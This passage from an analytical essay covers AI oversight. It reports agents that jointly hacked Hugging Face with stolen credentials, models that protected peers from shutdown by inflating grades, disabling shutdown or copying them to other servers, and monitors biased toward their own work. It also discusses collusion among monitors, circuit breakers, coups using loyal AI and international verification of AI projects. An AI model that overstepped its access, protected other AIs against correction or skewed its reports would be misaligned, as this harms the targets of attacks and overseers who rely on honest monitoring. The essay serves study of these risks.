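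METR noticed no free riding among the agents, which is surprising given how much trouble it causes villages, states and students. A cartel needs penalties because its members want different things. About 95 per cent of these agents were copies of one research model, and most were trying to defeat the same scorer, so they may have had few conflicting goals.

Did any of them object? METR found a few cases:

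- One agent recognised the activity as malicious and took no part.
- One decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials.
- One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. The objector's name on the board matches that of the agent that had found the stolen credentials.
- One saw a private key in some logs and called on the board for urgent containment.
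- Between three and six considered alerting people or reporting the activity outside the board. None did.

The 500 or so agents that used the board without joining the attack should not count as objectors, because more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack did join. Many of those that joined knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

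Some of the agents that thought about raising an alarm said that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to do it, though none of them looked for one, and others treated the message board as the authority to consult. We therefore can't tell from the absence of reports how many would have used a clearly marked channel to a person. Testing this would take few resources. Researchers could repeat the ExploitGym conditions in a secure simulation, give half of the agents a reporting channel and compare the two groups. Models do sometimes report wrongdoing by people. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, when it had email access and instructions to act boldly, sometimes wrote to the authorities about apparent fraud in test scenarios.

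### Coordination without a long-term plan

The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can organise themselves on a large scale without being asked, but much weaker evidence that they share a lasting aim. A shared short-term problem explains most of what they did. According to an automated classification that the investigators did not check in detail, 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour showed an interest in the scorer, and 21 in helping their peers or the group. The agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks but rarely about evading people.

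The agents may also have thought they were following instructions. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had sometimes included collaborating with other agents, and the board was full of requests and assignments. METR did not examine how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to cover the motives behind the misbehaviour and how they arose. The remedy depends on those motives, because removing impossible tasks might have prevented this attack but would do little about agents that wanted to escape oversight for its own sake.

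The incident also doesn't refute Drexler's argument that designers can make collusion hard, since most of his conditions were missing. The agents had similar histories and goals, could all contact each other, and could see what the others were doing. But the incident counts against relying on a potential informer in every group, because any of the 1,200 agents could have tried to expose the plan and none did for several days.

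### Would an AI monitor report another AI?

Experiments on these questions began to appear in 2026. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model learned about its past dealings with another AI system, then received a task that could lead to that system's shutdown, with no instruction to protect it. Fortune (2026) describes a version in which the model had to grade its peer's work. Some models raised a poor performer's score to keep it above the threshold for shutdown. Others disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the peer to another server. Some graded honestly only when they thought people were watching.

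All eight models protected their peers in some way, at rates of up to 99 per cent. They protected cooperative peers more, but also protected some they recognised as uncooperative. The highest rate isn't typical, and the scenarios made the consequences for the peer unusually obvious. Still, a monitor that changes its report to save the system it monitors has failed, whatever the reason.

Finding a remedy depends partly on knowing why the models protect one another. The researchers suggested to Fortune that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong, favours the first explanation. It confirmed the main results on five of the models, but found no significant difference between protecting an AI system from shutdown and protecting a human employee from dismissal.

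If the models are generally lenient, designers can separate the judgement from its consequences. A monitor could decide whether a rule was broken without knowing whose work it was or what would happen next, and people could decide on the penalty. This wouldn't help if the file itself revealed the stakes, or if the monitors had agreed to protect each other and could recognise each other's work.

Models are also lenient towards themselves. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that they rate the same action as safer and more correct when it is presented as their own. In one setting, this bias made a monitor five times more likely to approve a change to a program after a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the AI system reads. Developers may not notice the problem, because they often test monitors on work by people or other models, where the bias doesn't show.

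The bias seems to depend at least partly on the identity a model is given. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when Gemini was told it was ChatGPT, it tended to associate ChatGPT with good qualities. An instruction to stay neutral did not measurably reduce this tendency. Hiding who did the work is therefore likely to be more useful than asking the model to be impartial.

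METR faced these problems in its own investigation. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although about 5 per cent of the attackers ran on the same model. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis did not clearly say that this was deceptive. Another copy, asked to review the case, wrote that the first might have made it sound too worrying, partly because the other agents on the board had approved. The investigators found no specific lie, but they could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

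### Missing the same violation without any agreement

Two monitors that both stay silent may be colluding, or they may have the same blind spot. A shared blind spot is a correlated error, which can occur without the monitors having goals, exchanging messages or being aware of each other. Planted violations can help to distinguish collusion from correlated error if two AI monitors each examine, say, 100 of them under different conditions.

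| What the monitors are told | Missed by each | Missed by both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the author or each other | 20 | 4 | Unrelated mistakes |
| Nothing about the author or each other | 20 | 15 | Correlated error |
| A report will shut down the AI system that did the work | 35 | 28 | Leniency as well |
| The same, and they can exchange messages | 60 | 58 | Possibly collusion |

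If the monitors' mistakes are unrelated, both should miss the same violation in about 4 cases (20 per cent of 20 per cent). If they both miss the same 15 while working separately on anonymous files, they have a shared weakness. The extra misses in the third row show leniency, but each monitor could be lenient independently of the other. Only the last row suggests that they are influencing each other, and even there one may be honestly persuading the other that nothing is wrong. Distinguishing collusion from honest persuasion would require examining their messages, or what they do when one of them stops going along with the other.

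Preventing monitors from communicating can stop them from colluding, but it doesn't remove the blind spots they share. Using differently trained monitors should help, though less than one might hope. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The larger and more accurate models, which designers would most want as monitors, may therefore add the least to each other.

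Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another language model. For example, a program that counts connections to outside computers can't judge whether an action is ethical, but no argument can change its count. Such checks miss whatever their designers didn't think to measure, so they work best alongside AI monitors.

### Watching a whole population of agents

Monitoring agents one by one can miss what a group can do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that AI with general human abilities might first appear as a network of more limited agents that pass tasks to one another, and that there might be no clear moment when it arrived. The paper proposes four layers of defence: the design of the market in which agents deal with each other, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation.

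The market would be separate from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check the agents' output before it affected the real world. Monitors would look for groups that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information. The ExploitGym message board would probably have matched both descriptions. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 times.

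The proposal also includes circuit breakers, which automatically halt activity when some measure of danger passes a threshold, as stock exchanges suspend trading after a sharp fall. OpenAI's experience shows how a halt can fail. On 4 July, agents put so much traffic through the software store that it broke down. OpenAI investigated, paused a number of evaluations, fixed a security flaw and replaced the store, which erased the messages agents had been leaving there. It restarted the experiments on 7 July. By the next afternoon, the new agents were sending messages again, because the pause had not removed their reason or ability to communicate.

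A circuit breaker also has to act quickly. Agents could run their own programs on Hugging Face's systems less than 12 hours after the first successful intrusion. An automatic halt could have worked in that time, but a committee might not have acted soon enough. If the threshold is too low, false alarms will interrupt honest work, and operators will be tempted to raise it. Agents that know the threshold could also stay just below it, as many of the pollution readings in Gujarat did.

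Tomašev and colleagues say their layers would be robust enough if their failures were largely uncorrelated. That condition is hard to meet if language models design the market rules, test the agents and read the alarms. It is also unclear who would keep most of the world's agents inside such a market when connecting them to everything is more profitable.

Somebody must also have the authority to stop the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations:

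| Situation | Who governs the agents | What one organisation can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | Change or stop any of them |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under agreed rules | Control its own agents and rely on the agreement for the rest |
| Open environments | Nobody in particular | Control its own agents and depend on public infrastructure |

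The table helps identify who can act, but being able to act is not enough. OpenAI governed every agent on the message board and could have stopped them all, but it didn't do so in time, and the victims were outside its control. An agreement between OpenAI and Hugging Face could have given Hugging Face the right to demand an immediate halt, as long as Hugging Face knew whose agents were attacking.

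Reid and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the people behind an agent break the agreed rules. This keeps the analysis manageable, but those are the hard cases for mutual monitoring. A company that gains from its agents' price-fixing has little reason to report them, and its partners may prefer to join in. Monitoring through shared agreements therefore needs random inspections and rewards for reporting as much as any other kind of monitoring does.

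A third proposal is to tie every agent to someone who can be punished. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a registry that links each AI agent to one or more identified legal persons, such as a company. Software would check the agent's actions against its legal permissions in real time, and the permissions could be revoked. They argue that courts are too slow and too far removed from the digital systems involved. California did not sue OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks until November 2026, four months after one of them, the break-in at Hugging Face.

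Punishing the agent makes little sense. Some of the agents on the message board were willing to end their own runs to help the others, so a threat to shut them down would not have deterred them. Fining the company gives it a reason to supervise its agents. A registry could also cap how often agents act and how much money they move, which would limit the damage done before anyone noticed. But the cap has to apply to all of an owner's agents together. Otherwise the owner could evade it by copying agents (the Sybil problem), which is far easier than setting up shell companies.

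Registration cannot restrain agents that nobody registers, including any that learn to copy themselves, a danger Blycha and colleagues point out. Other organisations could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. That would hinder them in markets where everyone checks, but an agent can use a stolen identity. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got in with the help of stolen credentials for existing accounts, so a check on the account holder alone would have found a legitimate customer.

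## Can AI developers and states hold one another in check?

A registry can trace an AI agent to its owner, but it does little to restrain an owner who is more powerful than whoever keeps it. Today a few companies and the governments with authority over them decide what the most capable agents may do.

### Power without people who can refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could free rulers from depending on subordinates who might refuse an order. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might need almost no human help to seize power.

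Suppose an illegal plan needs twenty officials, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that all twenty go along is about 12 per cent. If AI systems that always obey replace eighteen of them, the chance rises to 81 per cent.

A leader might order AI systems for the army or the civil service that are openly loyal to that leader. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into the systems during training, and the systems might pass it on to later ones they help build. Or a small group might keep the best systems to itself and use them for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

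Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power. They also want outside experts to check these systems for hidden loyalties, and several parties to have access to the most capable ones. An experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 suggests how much access the experts would need. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. A competent conspirator would probably hide a loyalty better than the researchers hid that aim.

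These safeguards depend on someone inside the country who can enforce them. If the government itself is seizing power, other states may be the remaining check.

### When would a state attack a rival's AI project?

A state that fears a rival's AI project has to act on incomplete information. Suppose it would lose 1,000 units if the rival became dominant, and 50 if it sabotaged the project, mostly through retaliation. On average it gains by attacking whenever it thinks the chance of dominance is above 5 per cent, so it might attack a project that is nearly 95 per cent likely to be harmless.

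Strategists have proposed three ways to manage this danger.

| Strategy | What states must detect | Who acts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened sabotage | A project that could bring dominance or escape control | Any state able to sabotage it | Mistaken attacks and escalation to war |
| Shared monitoring and off-switches | Secret computing, and misuse of the shared facilities | An international body or a minority of its members | Capture of the body, or blackmail by the minority |
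| Demonstrated restraint | Whether the leading state has really limited itself | The leading state and whoever holds its pledges | The leading state changes its mind when nobody can punish it |

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that the great powers are already close to a standoff. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that tries to gain a monopoly on power through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it is complete. Their response could escalate in steps:

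1. Spy on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly damage the training of the model, for example by making chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply with hacking.
4. Bomb the data centre or its power plant.
5. Attack many data centres, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

This needs no treaty, and it avoids the free riding that kept the villages from marching, because a single capable state can act and has its own survival at stake. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical. A data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could still recruit insiders or sabotage the construction.

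However, secret sabotage is an awkward basis for deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI training is unpredictable enough for attackers to pass off sabotage as an ordinary failure. But a victim that blames a software bug won't learn that its rivals are willing to act, and if a real bug occurs, it may blame them and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to make its readiness to sabotage common knowledge. But a state that reveals how it would sabotage a rival helps that rival prepare, so it can advertise its willingness more easily than its ability.

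The standoff also requires data centres to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose agreements not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles until the United States withdrew in 2002. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and using the threat of attack to obtain inspections. Inspections would help a state tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service, which matters a great deal if the state would attack on a 5 per cent suspicion of such a bid.

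Most countries could not carry out such attacks and would depend on those that could. The threat of attack also does not protect citizens whose own government uses AI against them, as long as foreign powers feel safe.

### Sharing the off-switches

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would formalize this standoff through an international body. The body would concentrate most of the world's advanced computing power in a few facilities, develop AI there and monitor what the systems did. It would punish minor violations by cutting a state off from the best models. For serious violations, it would also reduce the state's access to ordinary computing power, but this penalty would require more votes.

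The members could themselves stop the body or one another. A minority of perhaps 30 per cent of them could switch off computing facilities remotely. As a last resort, a state with suitable missiles could destroy a facility. The body would build its facilities in remote places to limit deaths from such a strike.

With twenty equal members, any six could order a shutdown, so protecting a dangerous project would require at least fifteen to hold back. This is a strong defence against collusion to ignore the danger. But six allies could also threaten to switch off systems that hospitals and banks depend on. It would be safer to let six members halt the training of a new model, since pausing training is usually harmless, and to require many more to switch off systems already in use.

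The proposed body would itself be extremely powerful. The strategy restricts the body's use of advanced AI mainly to making AI safe and building defences, and relies on missiles if the body breaks these limits. But an organisation with by far the best AI might learn to stop the missiles, and then nobody could enforce the limits.

Getting states to join is also difficult. The strategy recommends that threatened states warn that they may intervene, but keep their exact thresholds ambiguous so that they are never forced to attack. That flexibility is useful to a state acting alone, but it makes joint action harder because people who must resist together need to know when someone has crossed a threshold.

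### Can the strongest state bind itself?

The leading state could try to convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this and presents it as being in the country's own interest, because it would avoid a war that its rivals might start out of fear.

They identify two reasons for rivals to doubt such a promise. The "power shift" problem is that penalties that matter today may not matter to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. Losing its trading partners, for example, would do it little harm if it no longer needed them. The "type shift" problem is that the government's intentions may change. Voters may choose a more aggressive leader, or a leader who never wanted to dominate anyone may start to want to once it becomes possible.

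An expensive gesture of goodwill doesn't help, as a simplified version of the model shows. Suppose war would cost the United States 20. Dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. If the gesture would persuade the rivals not to attack, a restrained government would pay up to 20 for it. An aggressive one would pay up to 120, because it would both avoid the war and dominate them later. The rivals therefore learn nothing from seeing the government pay.

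A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive government does better by keeping its word. But if AI raises the value of dominance to 1,000, a penalty of 100 is far too small.

One way to create a large penalty is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could destroy them if the United States attacked somebody. The chips could stay there indefinitely, because if they had a return date, an aggressive government could wait until it got them back before attacking. It might try to seize the chips by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its victim.

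Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would have to confirm that such weapons made up most of the American arsenal and that nobody was secretly building ordinary ones. Both sides would also have reasons to fool the sensors. A missile that switches itself off when it enters a certain country's airspace is more practical, because it only has to detect its own location.

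A third mechanism would automatically lock the attacker's own weapons, AI systems or financial infrastructure after a first strike. Patell and Guest compare it to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any party to the agreement could report a serious violation, and United Nations sanctions then returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member's veto, which can normally block sanctions, could here block only continued relief. Britain, France and Germany began the process in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, so even automatic penalties depend on states being willing to enforce them.

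Laws could also make it harder for one leader to act alone, for example by giving Congress a greater say over the use of force. Patell and Guest warn that the wording of such laws matters. A 2014 bill defined a significant conflict partly as a combat operation "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week. An automated attack lasting one afternoon might meet neither condition.

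Patell and Guest concede that restraint would be hard to demonstrate if rivals were sure that the United States would gain overwhelming power and would want to use it against them. They are more hopeful if rivals are unsure, because the promise then has to reassure them only a little. In the earlier example, a rival that lowers its estimate of the danger from 8 to 4 per cent no longer gains by attacking.

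### Counting, capping and checking chips

States could judge the danger better if they knew who was training which AI systems. Tracking chips is the easiest way to start, since few factories can make advanced ones and the largest data centres are hard to hide.

In 2025, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published a study of about 500 AI supercomputers. The United States had about 75 per cent of their combined computing power and China about 15 per cent. Companies owned 80 per cent of it, up from 40 per cent in 2019. These are rough figures from early 2025, and the study covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. If they are roughly right, and if computing power were all that counted, the rest of the world acting together would fall far short of the United States.

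Counting chips could begin at the factory, with a register of each chip's owner and location. A chip can help prove where it is by answering a signed electronic request. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the sender, because light covers 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal must travel both ways. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install.

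A chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would check that the record could have produced the fingerprints on a random sample of chips. They could repeat parts of the training on a computer that both they and the developer trusted, so the model would never leave the developer's control.

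Inspectors can check for forbidden use by examining a small sample of a developer's chips. If a developer secretly uses 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden model, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those 1,000. But they can't sample chips they don't know about.

The parties could verify a cap on computing power without publishing their totals, using the same cryptography that verifies the villages' spear limit. More ambitiously, secure hardware beside each chip could block work that broke an agreed rule. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that this technology may take several years to develop.

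A 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues describes six largely independent ways to verify an international agreement on AI, including security features inside chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and programmes for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance, but that some of the technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested. In February 2026, Patell and Guest still considered it at an early stage. The attacks on secure enclaves are a reason to be cautious about any method that relies on a single kind of hardware.

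Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect code inside a data centre and report only whether the developer was complying, much as a warhead test reveals only whether there is a match. They call the idea speculative. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting system, but models have protected one another in experiments, which is some reason not to trust it.

Even good inspections become outdated, because a developer could pass one and then cheaply retrain the model to remove its refusals. Caps on computing power also become less strict as methods improve. If developers need a third as much computing power each year for the same result, a cap has to fall to a ninth of its original level within two years to stay equally strict. Somebody therefore needs the authority to lower it, and the largest developers will have a reason to object.

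### What companies and governments had agreed by late 2026

The monitoring developers have accepted is much more modest. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a team from METR employee-level access in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

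Other evaluators have less freedom. Those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Both companies choose their own evaluators. NDTV cites a Reuters report that the companies had sought considerable control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. That removes one of the conflicts of interest that affected the pollution auditors in Gujarat, but a company that dislikes a report can still choose another evaluator next time. If METR finds a serious danger, it can tell the public, but it has no power to stop a model.

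OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

President Trump and executives of six companies had signed that one-page accord on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers of oversight:

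- controls on models during training and use
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. The accord is voluntary, and breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own. Its signatories said only that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that contains many of the same principles.

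Some American states have gone further. Crowell & Moring reports that Illinois requires safety audits and that California passed laws in October 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors. A legal requirement stops companies from declining audits, and validation can keep out incompetent auditors. Neither makes an auditor independent if the company selects and pays it, so a state could also assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund, as Gujarat did. The state would still have to be willing to penalise companies that failed their audits.

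Countries have even fewer means of checking one another. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, but talks do not let either side inspect the other's data centres or set a penalty for broken promises. Patell and Guest regard private assurances as weak evidence of intentions because a state gives up nothing by making them. They still see value in regular meetings, where officials can negotiate stronger commitments and notice when a rival's intentions seem to be changing.

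None of these arrangements requires developers to inspect one another, but Anthropic and OpenAI did so on a small scale in 2025, when they tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. Rivals have expertise that most outsiders lack and a commercial reason to look hard for faults. But because they compete, each would hesitate to show the other an unreleased model, and each might exaggerate what it found.

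### Could a safety agreement become a cartel?

The signatories of the White House accord plan to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

It is reasonable to worry that developers could use safety as an excuse to collude, because an agreement to slow down can be profitable even if it makes nobody safer. Suppose three developers each spend 30 a year trying to overtake the others, and would earn the same revenue if each spent only 10. Slowing down together saves each of them 20 a year, while their customers wait longer for better products. But the same slowdown might also prevent a disaster, so the fact that developers profit from it doesn't prove that they are using the danger as an excuse.

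The terms of the agreement help show its purpose. A rule that stops any developer from releasing a model until it passes a test for help with biological weapons addresses a particular danger, while a rule that fixes each company's share of computing power at its present level mainly protects the companies. Expensive tests can also protect the largest developers if only they can afford them, so newcomers and independent scientists should help set the standards.

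The developers also don't need to see each other's plans. Accurate information about competitors can help companies keep prices high, as buyers of concrete in Denmark discovered. An outside body could collect the figures on computing power and announce only whether any developer had exceeded the limit. Competitors would still have a strong reason to report cheating, since a developer that secretly trains a better model takes their customers.

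Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act already offers a possible procedure. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. Federal officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission monitor the agreements for harm to competition.

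This would help stop the companies from abusing the agreement, but a government that wanted exclusive control of the best AI could still use the meetings to learn what each company had and to press them all to cooperate. Courts, legislators and excluded developers therefore need a way to challenge such an agreement, and enough information to do so.
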